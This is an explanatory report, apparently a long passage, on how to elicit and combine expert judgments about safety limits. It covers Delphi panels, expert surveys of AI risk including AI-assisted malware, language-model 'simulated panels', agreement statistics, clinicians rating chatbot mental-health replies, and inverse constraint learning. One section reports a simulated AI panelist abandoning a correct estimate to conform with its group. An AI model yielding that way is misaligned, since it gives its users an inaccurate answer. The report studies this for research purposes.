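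Researchers can test whether case ratings are repeatable by giving the same list of cases to separate panels. In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures* (1998), Paul Shekelle and colleagues formed three panels of nine for coronary procedures that restore blood flow to the heart, and three more for hysterectomy. Pairs of heart panels agreed on whether the procedure was inappropriate in 94 to 96% of cases, and pairs of hysterectomy panels in 70 to 88%.

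Agreement was much lower after correction for chance, with scores of 0.52 for the heart panels and 0.51 for the hysterectomy panels on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Raw agreement on the heart cases was high partly because the panels called few of them inappropriate. When the researchers applied the ratings to real patients, the share of procedures classed as inappropriate could double depending on which panel's ratings they used. The heart panels agreed much better on which patients *needed* the procedure, with a corrected score of 0.83.

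That contrast is discouraging for safety limits, because the panels' judgments were least repeatable on what doctors should not do. A van company that convened only one panel would not know how much its limit depended on which nine drivers came. It could find out by running a second panel on even a sample of the cases.

### Better reasons or conformity

Estimates almost always move closer together between rounds, but a narrower spread doesn't show that they have become more accurate. Suppose a van needs 14 meters to stop, and five experts estimate 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15. If everyone moves halfway toward the median only because it is the median, the estimates become 10, 10.5, 11, 12.5 and 13. The spread has halved, but the median is still 11. Suppose instead that the expert who said 14 mentions a test with a loaded van, and the three lowest estimates rise to 13. The spread narrows again, but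 the median also rises to 13, close to the true distance.

In a Delphi study about the goals of a school of education, participants first rated one item below average. Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant (1971) then falsely told them that the group had rated it highly, and in the next round they rated it well above average. Fred Woudenberg reviewed the research in *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) and concluded that the procedure is very good at producing consensus, but mainly through pressure to conform.

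Rowe and Wright thought the type of feedback mattered. In their 1996 experiment, people who received others' reasons changed their forecasts less than people who saw only numbers, but the changes they did make tended to be improvements. That is a good argument for collecting reasons in every round and for not pressing experts who decide not to change their answers.

In a more recent pilot study by Murray and colleagues, cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware with the help of a language model. The experts learned the hardest hacking puzzle that the model could solve, and that the chance of success without a model was 25%. They discussed their estimates in two separate groups, which received the same material and followed the same process. These are their individual estimates for the fourth of five puzzles.

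| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

The experts within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A came to think that a model able to solve such puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B came to think that the puzzles were too tidy to be much use for judging real attacks. Both arguments are reasonable, and either group alone would have looked like a panel approaching consensus. The groups were tiny, and the experts had only five minutes to discuss each puzzle.

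Some experts change their answers to correct a mistake. On the easiest puzzle, one expert in Group B went from 75% to 30% after the discussion. He had probably misread the question, but he left no written reason, so he may have given in to the others. Organizers can avoid this uncertainty by asking everyone who changes an answer to write down why. They can also split a panel in two, as Murray and colleagues did, and treat the difference between the halves' answers as part of the result.

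### Expert panels on AI risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger Delphi study, with 272 experts from 37 countries. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk but rated harm only in areas they knew, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Between rounds, they saw histograms of the answers, the original comments, and summaries of those comments.

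The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

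Saeri and colleagues state that these figures summarize what the experts believed and are not calibrated frequencies. Some of the experts volunteered through a public form, and people who answer surveys about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The experts also disagreed sharply about how many points to give catastrophe, and the averages don't show this disagreement.

The definition of catastrophic harm adds to the uncertainty. It covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or equally grave damage to things like democracy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year. If AI caused just 4% of that over five years, the losses would reach $100 billion. An expert who added up all the losses would call that outcome catastrophic, while one who pictured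 a single enormous attack would not, even if both expected the same events.

The study also asked who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, and applied a strict test of consensus to these answers. An item passed if at least 90% of its answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it. Of the items with a median answer of "extremely vulnerable", 81% passed, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The researchers conclude that experts agree most about the extremes.

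Arithmetic explains part of that difference, however. The median on a five-point scale can be 5 only if at least about half of the answers are 5, so such an item has already nearly met the 60% requirement, whereas a median of 3 doesn't require nearly as many answers of 3. The same would happen with van drivers, whose formal consensus would be strongest on obviously reckless speeds and weakest near the limit, where the company most needs it.

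SaferAI, a research organization that also ran the malware pilot, used the IDEA protocol to model the risk of ransomware attacks on smaller companies. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. Each was asked for a best guess, a range and a reason for each of up to 50 combinations of risk factor and AI capability. Professional forecasters led the discussion between the two rounds.

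Besides the two odd sets of answers mentioned in the previous section, the researchers found that experts varied widely in how consistently they gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's. The correlation between distance and width averaged .38, but it was .80 for one expert and .08 for another. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, although probabilities cannot exceed 100% and so have less room to vary.

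*Scalable Delphi* reanalyzed the same experts' answers and found that the spread of their estimates shrank by about a quarter between rounds. Only 0.6% of their written explanations mentioned the group's average or feedback, so the experts were apparently moving toward the group, perhaps without noticing.

Collecting this many human estimates took so much work that the SaferAI researchers did it for only one of their nine risk models and used estimates from language models for the other eight. Anterola and colleagues propose common danger thresholds for AI companies but have not yet used a panel. The values in their cyber model are their own illustrative assumptions, which they say a mature version would replace partly with estimates elicited through IDEA.

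### Replacing the panel with language models

*Scalable Delphi* (February 2026) tested whether language models could fill every role in the procedure. Five copies of a model receive the same written evidence but different personas, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate with reasons. Another copy, acting as mediator, summarizes the answers without attributing them, and the five then revise their estimates. All the runs in the paper cost about $530 in total. A three-round study with people typically takes three to four months.

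Nobody knows the true answers to most risk questions, so the researchers, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz, began with numbers they could check. They hid one AI agent's score on a set of hacking tests and had the simulated panel estimate it from the other agents' scores and descriptions. Panels based on two leading models of 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the other agents' average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers removed the names and descriptions, the estimates had little or no relation to the true scores, so the models had evidently used that information. But the panelists' stated ranges contained the true score only 39 to 80% of the time.

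The researchers then compared simulated panels with human ones. On the malware questions from SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1's panel differed from Group A by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. A simulated panel can therefore produce estimates close to a human panel's, but this doesn't show that either is right, because the human groups disagreed with each other. For the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea level by 2050 under high warming, both simulated panels' estimates were about half the human experts' median.

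Answers from a simulated panel vary much less than its list of personas suggests. On the ransomware questions, different personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round, and by only 0.5 after seeing the mediator's summary. The same persona running on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after the summary. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts. The paper recommends judging uncertainty from first-round answers and from several different models, because the final spread is too narrow.

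Simulated panelists can also conform. One ransomware question included an average payment of $550,000 and mentioned that 30% of victims pay. Panelists were meant to start from the average, but four of the five in each panel multiplied the two figures and started near $165,000. The fifth Claude panelist read the question as intended and started at $575,000. After the mediator reported that one expert was notably higher than the rest, it dropped to $275,000, saying it was an outlier. The fifth GPT panelist also read the question as intended, but it kept its answer and correctly explained why the others were lower.

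Because the panel was simulated, the researchers could read the panelists' reasoning, reword the question and run it again, after which every panelist started within 6% of $550,000. With human experts, the organizers might never have found out what went wrong. Simulated panels are probably most useful because they are easy to repeat. A company could test its questions on one and fix the ambiguous wording before asking busy drivers.

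In SaferAI's own comparison, its simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also sometimes judged a more capable AI to be less helpful to attackers than a less capable one, even though, in this setup, the more capable AI could do everything the other could.

### Practice that nobody wrote down

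A language model can draw on anything about driving that reached its training data, including much that the drivers at one depot never thought to tell their engineers. It might well suggest that children run toward ice cream trucks, and it can calculate stopping distances. But if nobody has recorded that children cut between the vans outside one school at ten past three, the model has no information about it. Prompting the model to answer as a driver with twenty years of experience doesn't help, because the persona adds no experience of that street.

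Speed and Metwally gave six sleep specialists and Gemini, Google's language model, the same 20 statements about treating insomnia. Gemini sided with the majority of specialists on 19 of them. The specialists' explanations drew on experience with patients, practicality and the stage of treatment, but Gemini's never did. On the remaining statement, about a newer class of sleeping pill, Gemini endorsed the drugs without reservation because they work in the short term, while the specialists were wary because long-term data were lacking.

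The paper also reports that Gemini reproduced most of the conclusions of six published expert panels, but it gives the match as 95% of 40 statements in one place and 84% of 32 in another. The researchers told the model to use only evidence from before each panel met, but this could not remove what it had learned in training from later publications, perhaps including the panels' own conclusions.

High overall agreement can hide disagreement on the cases that matter most for safety. Suppose 5 of a company's 100 driving cases depend on local knowledge that nobody has written down. A simulated panel that missed those 5 and matched the drivers on the rest would agree with them 95% of the time. The company should therefore report agreement separately for cases where the drivers' reasons mention something that is not in any manual or incident report.

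Records of practice can partly make up for this. If the company supplies vehicle tracker data, a model may detect that drivers slow down near the school every afternoon, even if no driver has mentioned it. The model could then suggest a reason, which the company would have to check by asking a driver or going to look.

### What a consensus supports

After its second round, the van company can report that seven of nine drivers from certain depots, who had seen certain evidence, rated driving 15 mph past a tall parked van as unacceptable. This result describes the panel's judgment and doesn't show that children start to get hurt at 15 mph or that they are safe at 12.

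Cardiology provides an example of the difference. In the 1980s, many cardiologists gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which predicted sudden death. In 1989, researchers on the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial reported that patients on two of the drugs had died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. A Delphi panel of those cardiologists would probably have reached a strong consensus in favor of the drugs, and adding a simulated panel that had read the same journals would not have helped. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note of their own comparisons in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

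Claims about harm require comparing the ratings with patient outcomes. In *Underuse of Coronary Revascularization Procedures* (2001), Harry Hemingway and colleagues followed London heart patients for whom bypass surgery was appropriate according to a nine-member panel's ratings. About a quarter had received only medication, and they died or had a heart attack at roughly four times the rate of those who had surgery. Some of them may have been too ill for surgery, which would exaggerate the difference. The result is still evidence that the ratings identified patients who benefit from surgery.

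The van company could check its tracker data in a similar way, by comparing how often hard braking follows passes at speeds the panel rated low and at speeds it rated high. If the rates were the same on similar streets, the panel's limit would still accurately record what nine drivers thought, but the company would have little reason to believe that the limit protects anyone.

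## What to do when experts disagree about the limit

Suppose a van company asks three of its drivers in Montreal for the highest safe speed past a tall parked van on a wet street. They answer 20, 22 and 40 km/h (about 12, 14 and 25 mph). The mean is 27 km/h, which two of the three consider too fast. A panel can decide in advance how much agreement counts as consensus, but the company still needs a limit if the panel doesn't reach it. How the company should set that limit depends on why the third driver said 40.

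### Four reasons for a different answer

The third driver may have made a slip, pictured a different street, held different factual beliefs about the danger, or been willing to accept more risk. The company can test for each of these explanations.

| Reason | Test | If the test confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Repeat the case weeks later, mixed in with others | Use the answer he gives consistently |
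| Different reading of the case | Have him describe the street, then restate the case with the missing details | Rewrite the case and ask everyone again |
| Different factual belief | Ask how often a van would hit someone at each speed | Measure it, or pool the experts' estimates |
| Different tolerance of risk | Ask for the highest rate of strikes he would accept | Refer the question to whoever is entitled to decide it |

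Running the tests in this order makes sense because an estimate for the wrong street is useless. All three drivers should get the repeated cases. If each driver's answers usually shift by 2 km/h from one month to the next, the first two drivers don't really disagree.

If the third driver says 40 km/h again, even when the case mentions the sidewalk behind the parked van, the company asks for his estimates. In the first section's invented table, a van going 25 mph (about 40 km/h) hits a pedestrian once in 400,000 passes. He may think it happens once in 20 million. The company can then show him that, with the same braking figures as before, a van needs 5.9 meters to stop from 20 km/h and 17.9 meters from 40 km/h.

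If he accepts the figure of 1 in 400,000 and still says 40, he seems to tolerate more risk than his colleagues. But few people have a feel for such small rates, and he may lower his limit when told that a fleet making 100,000 of these passes a day would hit someone every four days. The company should also check that his answers are consistent. If his own estimates and maximum imply 25 km/h, something else is influencing his answer of 40, perhaps a cue he hasn't mentioned, and an interviewer should talk to him again.

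### Measuring agreement

A team with hundreds of cases can't question every expert about each one, but agreement statistics help it find the cases and experts to ask about. Suppose three drivers rate four clips from 1 (clearly unacceptable) to 5 (clearly acceptable).

| Clip | Driver A | Driver B | Driver C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 |
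| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 |

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from differences between the cases:

ICC = *V*(cases) / (*V*(cases) + *V*(experts) + *V*(rest))

Here the clip averages have a variance of 0.67 and the driver averages a variance of 1.33. No variance is left over, because driver C is always exactly two points below the others. The ICC is 0.67 / (0.67 + 1.33 + 0), or 0.33. With messier data, an analyst subtracts the part of each variance that random error would produce before calculating the ICC.

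This version measures *absolute agreement*, meaning whether the experts give the same scores. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) pairs it with a *consistency* version, which leaves out *V*(experts) and so measures whether the experts see the same differences between cases. The drivers' consistency ICC is a perfect 1. A consistency ICC well above the absolute one is a sign of systematic bias between raters (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019, *Intraclass correlation*). The company would learn that it needs to ask driver C one general question about strictness instead of four about clips.

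*Krippendorff's alpha* compares the disagreement within cases with the disagreement to be expected if the ratings had been shuffled among the cases:

*α* = 1 − *D*(observed) / *D*(expected)

For numerical ratings, *D* is the average squared difference between two ratings. The three pairs of ratings for each clip differ by 0, 2 and 2 points, so the observed *D* is (0 + 4 + 4)/3 = 2.67. The average over all pairs of the twelve ratings is 3.03, so alpha is 1 − 2.67/3.03 = 0.12. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) recommends alpha when some ratings are missing or the number of raters varies from case to case. Alpha also works for unordered categories.

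Alpha can be negative even when experts don't hold opposite views. If the drivers had rated clip 4 the same as clips 2 and 3, all three drivers would still agree that clip 1 was the best and the others were equal, but alpha would be −0.14 because the ratings would vary less between clips than between drivers. For the same reason, both statistics tend to be low when the cases are very alike.

Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for decisions about deployment. These thresholds are conventions, and other researchers use different ones. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance.

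### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed study of experts disagreeing about safe AI behavior. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models produced 360 responses. Three certified psychiatrists practiced with a shared rubric for 90 minutes, then separately rated every response on eight scales from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it.

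| Scale | ICC | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
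| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

These ICCs measure absolute agreement, and all are below 0.40, which the researchers class as poor reliability. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would raise the figures to between 0.22 and 0.56.

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The six most disputed responses all concerned one or the other. When responses are grouped by type of risk, however, the psychiatrists disagreed slightly more about those that might reinforce hallucinations. Ratings of these responses differed from the psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.602 points, compared with 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. The average was lowest for ADHD, at 0.461. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is probably not due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

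In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Rater A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it couldn't. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold response a failure if it made the person close the chat. Rater C stressed that advice suited to one culture may be wrong in another. Because a chatbot can't know who is reading, C gave high marks for boundaries only when the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Few responses did, and C gave 92% of them all a 2. On boundaries, A was satisfied if a response didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 responses that A gave a 4 for boundaries, C gave 163 a 2.

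The researchers conclude that the disagreement reflects defensible clinical philosophies and that more training would not remove it. They think that discussing the cases until everyone agreed would mean making someone give up a reasonable position. The four tests suggest a more cautious reading.

Nobody rated a response twice, so we can't tell how many differences were slips. On boundaries, the psychiatrists also seem to have read the rubric differently. It requires a "clear role statement" for a 4, which C took literally and A didn't. The researchers could have asked separately whether the response says it comes from an AI and whether it should. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed on the first question for nearly every response. Alpha for this scale was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as one rater scoring high where the others scored low. One rater who is strict about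 almost everything would produce the same result, as driver C did.

Some of the disagreement was about facts. Rater B pointed out that each rater has to imagine the person receiving the response and may imagine someone different. A company could also measure whether a disclaimer drives users away. Even without these differences, a conflict of values may well remain, since A and C would probably still disagree about what an AI owes its users. The study doesn't show how large that conflict is, and the interviews don't settle it because, as Nisbett and Wilson found, explanations given afterwards can be unreliable.

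The meaning of C's harm scores is also in doubt. On the printed rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores apparently mean that C saw the least danger. The paper interprets them as meaning that C saw the most, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere. Either C thought the responses were harmless but inadequate, or C read the scale backwards. Repeating a single case with a follow-up question would have shown whether C had misread the scale.

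With only three raters, nobody can tell whether a difference in ratings comes from a rater's outlook or from the individual. C may be typical of psychiatrists who emphasize culture, or just an unusually strict rater. The 95% confidence interval for the overall ICC is narrow (0.245 to 0.293) because there were so many responses, but it gives little idea of how three other psychiatrists would have rated them. These three had all trained in the United States. Jafari and colleagues present the result as an existence proof that needs replication, and it is convincing as one. Experts with good credentials, a shared rubric and some practice can still disagree too much for their average to serve as a safety standard.

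### Where clinicians agreed better

Spring Health, a mental health company, developed VERA-MH to test how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In an early trial, 15 clinicians rated simulated conversations, and two clinicians rating the same conversation disagreed 57% of the time. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) attributes the disagreement to limited training and answer options that were hard to tell apart.

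The company then revised the rubric and gave clinicians a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) report the results in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Six clinicians trained with the form, and three of them rated each of 90 new conversations on five aspects of safety. Alpha was 0.77. Pairs of clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, or 17%, compared with 57% earlier.

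The conversations and answer options had also changed, so better training and wording may not explain all of the improvement. The six clinicians also worked for the company that wrote the rubric, and they received feedback on their agreement along the way. In 27.5% of their disagreements, one clinician saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm.

The form didn't remove the conflict of values. It already set out what a chatbot should do, based on guidelines and consultation with outside clinicians and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. The six clinicians only had to judge whether the chatbot had done it. A/C disputes over disclaimers would come up while the rubric was being written, and the agreement statistics don't cover that stage.

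Other studies also suggest that agreement depends heavily on the question. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 examples of emotional support from language models. After correction for chance, their agreement was 0.80 on how far a response soothed the user, but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, but this figure is not corrected for chance. If the clinicians called three-quarters of the responses desirable, they would agree 62.5% of the time by chance alone, and 74% agreement would fall to about 0.3 after correction.

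### Inspectors who checked each other's work

Discussion can reduce disagreement among experts who apply the same rules. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes an experiment with the food-safety inspectors of King County, which includes Seattle. The health department randomly assigned half of them to peer review, in which they visited restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague one day a week for 16 weeks. The two inspectors scored violations separately and then compared their findings.

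These joint visits produced the 60% disagreement mentioned in the second section. For example, two inspectors watched the same cooks make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether it was a violation. According to Ho, inspectors disagreed in some cases about how large a risk was and in others about what the code meant. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) adds that inspectors often cited violations differently even when they agreed on the risks. The department used the disagreements to find the most confusing parts of the code, then wrote guidance and held weekly training sessions on those parts.

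The researchers then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups had carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to find 17 to 19% more violations. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite anyone, so the group became more consistent as well as stricter. The visits also passed on unwritten knowledge. One inspector with 18 years' experience always asked deli managers to take the meat slicer apart, because a slicer can look clean but be dirty inside. Three colleagues said they had learned something from him.

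This is stronger evidence than a drop in disagreement between two rounds of a panel, because the inspectors were working alone when the researchers measured the effect. But the peer-review group received discussion, guidance and training together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them worked. Substantial differences between inspectors also remained. Finding more violations doesn't prove that fewer diners fell ill, since studies have reached different conclusions about whether inspection scores predict outbreaks.

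King County's inspectors had a code and a department that could rule on its meaning, but the psychiatrists had neither when deciding what an AI must disclose. A company should therefore expect peer review to help most with misreadings and missing facts. If two drivers have the same tolerance of risk after a discussion, they may just be conforming, as can happen in a Delphi panel.

### Combining limits that still differ

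Suppose the Montreal drivers have repeated their answers, agreed on which street they mean and accepted the same strike rates, but still give limits of 20, 22 and 40 km/h. The company can turn these into one limit in several ways.

| Rule | Limit | Drivers who find it too fast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27 km/h | Two | One extreme answer can move it a long way |
| Median | 22 km/h | One | Ignores how serious the objection is |
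| Strictest credible limit | 20 km/h | None | One overcautious expert can set it |
| Majority with recorded dissent | 22 km/h | One | The minority is still outvoted |
| Deferral to a person | 20 km/h unless a person approves more | None, without approval | Somebody has to be available |

The mean is the worst choice here. Averaging helps when experts make independent errors about the same fact, because the errors partly cancel. But a limit that reflects tolerance of risk has no true value for the average to approach, and no driver recommended 27 km/h. If the third driver had said 60, the mean would have risen to 34 even though nobody had learned anything new about the street. Jafari and colleagues call aggregation a policy choice, because it determines which mistakes a system makes and who suffers from them. They object to averaging the psychiatrists' ratings for a similar reason, since the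 result would follow a clinical philosophy that none of the psychiatrists holds.

The median would stay at 22 however high the third driver's limit was. A majority vote on each speed gives the same answer, because two of the three accept 22 and only one accepts anything higher. Majority votes are more useful for yes-or-no verdicts, and they are safer if the organizers record the dissent and its reason, so that the specification can include both beside the limit. Bentley and colleagues used the majority rating as their standard, and in 113 of 450 cases one of the three clinicians had disagreed with it. If the dissenting clinician had seen a high potential for harm, a developer would want to know why.

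Taking the strictest limit protects against the case where the lone objector is right. But the limit must be credible, because without the four tests a typing error could set it. The tests matter more as the panel grows. If each expert has a 5% chance of giving a needlessly low limit, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three experts and 64% with twenty. Without the tests, a company that consulted more people would get a stricter van, even if the extra people knew nothing new.

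On a route with 30 kilometers of such streets, a van takes 90 minutes at 20 km/h, 82 minutes at 22 and 45 minutes at 40. Choosing 20 over 22 to satisfy the most cautious driver adds a modest eight minutes. The drawbacks grow when a company adopts the strictest view on everything. If three experts each forbid a different 10% of maneuvers, adopting the strictest view on every maneuver forbids 30%, and all three would consider the result far too cautious.

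Sometimes it isn't clear which expert's view is stricter. A chatbot that sends every sad user to a crisis line avoids one kind of harm, but rater B would expect some of those users to leave and not come back. Jafari and colleagues add that cutting off a supportive conversation may do the most harm to people with little access to professional care, while someone in acute crisis is in more danger if the chatbot fails to redirect them. A developer can't resolve the disagreement by choosing the more cautious expert, because each is cautious about a different harm.

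Deferral avoids writing a contested answer into the specification. Jafari and colleagues recommend it for the subjects on which experts disagree most, either by passing the case to a human reviewer or by having the system behave more conservatively. But a reviewer has to be available in time. Bentley and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of roughly 1.2 million users a week who indicate a suicide plan or intent. Ten minutes of human attention for each would take 200,000 hours a week, the work of 5,000 full-time staff. Only some of those conversations would be contested, but the system still needs a safe way to behave while the user waits, just as a van can drive at 20 km/h until someone answers.

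### Who can settle a question of value

Drivers have no special right to decide how often a van may hit a child. The company has even less right, because it profits from speed while residents bear most of the risk. A body that answers to those residents, such as the city or the provincial government, should decide.

With chatbots, the person most at risk is usually the user, and adults may normally accept risks to themselves. The case for letting users accept the risk is weakest in a suicidal crisis, when their judgment may be impaired and their family also has a stake. Jafari and colleagues name patients, caregivers, peer support specialists and community health workers as people whose experience should count alongside psychiatrists'. They expect that including these groups would make the disagreement more complex. Consultation therefore can't replace a decision, and someone with the authority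 to decide has to do so and publicly take responsibility for it. Where no law settles the matter, the developer has that role for now. Jafari and colleagues ask developers to disclose which experts' outlooks shaped a system and to acknowledge that other outlooks exist.

A government may take years to decide, and the vans are already on the road. Until it decides, the company can use the strictest credible limit and set a date to review it, so that a temporary limit doesn't become permanent by neglect. If the city has set a maximum of 30 km/h for the street, the company can choose 20, but it can't choose 40, even if one of its drivers is comfortable at that speed.

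## Learning limits from what experts do

A van company that wants to know its drivers' limits already has some evidence that doesn't depend on what they say. The trackers in its vans record speed, position and braking on every round. If drivers who are always in a hurry never pass a tall parked van at 20 mph, something is probably stopping them.

*Inverse constraint learning* turns this reasoning into an algorithm. Engineers supply *demonstrations* (recorded sequences of an expert's actions) and an assumed goal, such as finishing the round quickly. The algorithm computes what someone who cared only about that goal would have done. If an action would have served the goal well but the expert never took it, the algorithm infers that a limit forbids it.

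*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that must not break plates, whether it is making toast or cleaning the dishes. A human helper would know this without being told, so an engineer could easily forget to write it down.

### A goal with a limit attached

The algorithms assume that the expert is solving a constrained decision problem:

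choose *π* to maximize *J*(*π*, *r*), subject to *J*(*π*, *c*) ≤ *δ*

Here *π* is a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in every situation. The reward *r* measures how well each action serves the goal, and the cost *c* measures how badly it breaks the limit. *J* is the expected total over the whole task, and *δ* is the highest total cost allowed. Normally, engineers know *r* and *c* and compute the best policy. In inverse constraint learning, they know *r* and try to infer *c* from what the expert does.

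If *δ* is zero, the limit is hard and the expert never crosses it, as in "never more than 12 mph past a tall van." If *δ* is higher, the limit is soft, and she may sometimes cross it as long as the expected total stays within *δ*, as in "no more than one strike in 5 million passes."

Engineers could instead treat whatever the driver avoids as something she dislikes and subtract points for it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show how the two approaches can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a shortcut past the school is worth 10 points, the long way round is worth 9, and the driver always goes the long way. A penalty of 1.5 points on the shortcut explains her choice, because it lowers the shortcut's value to 8.5. A limit that forbids the shortcut explains it equally well. If roadworks then reduce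 the value of the long way to 8 points, a van trained with the penalty switches to the shortcut, while a van trained with the limit still goes the long way.

A van that learns a penalty for taking the shortcut will still take it when doing so saves enough time. But if the driver avoided the shortcut only because it was bumpy, a penalty describes her behavior better than a strict limit does, and her past trips can't show which reason she had. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) studied the reverse problem, in which engineers know the limits and want to learn the goal. They proved that a learned goal is guaranteed to carry over to new limits, or to a vehicle that responds differently, only if it matches the true goal up to a constant.

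### How much ten trips can show

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the limit that makes the recorded trips most probable. They assume that the expert favors trips with a high reward but doesn't always choose the best one:

*P*(trip) = exp(*R*(trip)) / *Z*

*R* is the trip's total reward, and exp is the exponential function. *Z* is the sum of exp(*R*) over all the trips the expert could make, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A limit removes the forbidden trips from *Z*, which makes every remaining trip more probable. Suppose that a driver without the limit would make a forbidden trip with probability *p*. If *N* recorded trips all respect the limit, they favor its existence by a factor of

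1 / (1 − *p*)ᴺ

For example, a driver without a limit might pass tall parked vans at 20 mph on half of her trips. If an expert never does this in ten trips, the evidence favors a limit by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. A driver without a limit might mount the sidewalk to get around a blockage on only 1% of trips, because it rarely saves time, so ten trips without it favor a limit by only about 1.1 to 1.

| How often a driver without the limit would do it | Evidence from ten trips without it | Trips needed for 1,024 to 1 |
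|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,024 to 1 | 10 |
| 30% | 35 to 1 | 20 |
| 10% | 2.9 to 1 | 66 |
| 1% | 1.1 to 1 | 690 |

Driving on the sidewalk is at least as dangerous as passing a van too fast, but the driver's record contains almost no evidence about it. Behavior reveals a limit only where the expert had a reason to cross it, so the company has to ask the expert about the other limits.

The table also shows how much the evidence depends on the assumed goal. If the company thinks a driver without a limit would speed past tall vans half the time, and the true figure is 30%, it will overstate its evidence after ten trips almost thirtyfold. The probability that the limit exists also depends on how common such limits are. If only one in a hundred such candidate limits is real, a ratio of 1,024 to 1 after ten trips gives odds of about 10 to 1 that this one is.

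The formula compares two explanations, a limit and free choice on each trip, but both may be wrong. Scobee and Sastry also count anything that is impossible for the expert as a constraint. In their car example, the law may rule out driving above 100 km/h, while a weak engine rules out accelerating faster than 4 meters per second squared. An algorithm given only the driving data can't distinguish the legal limit from the mechanical one, so it might impose the old van's acceleration limit as a safety rule on an automated van with a better engine.

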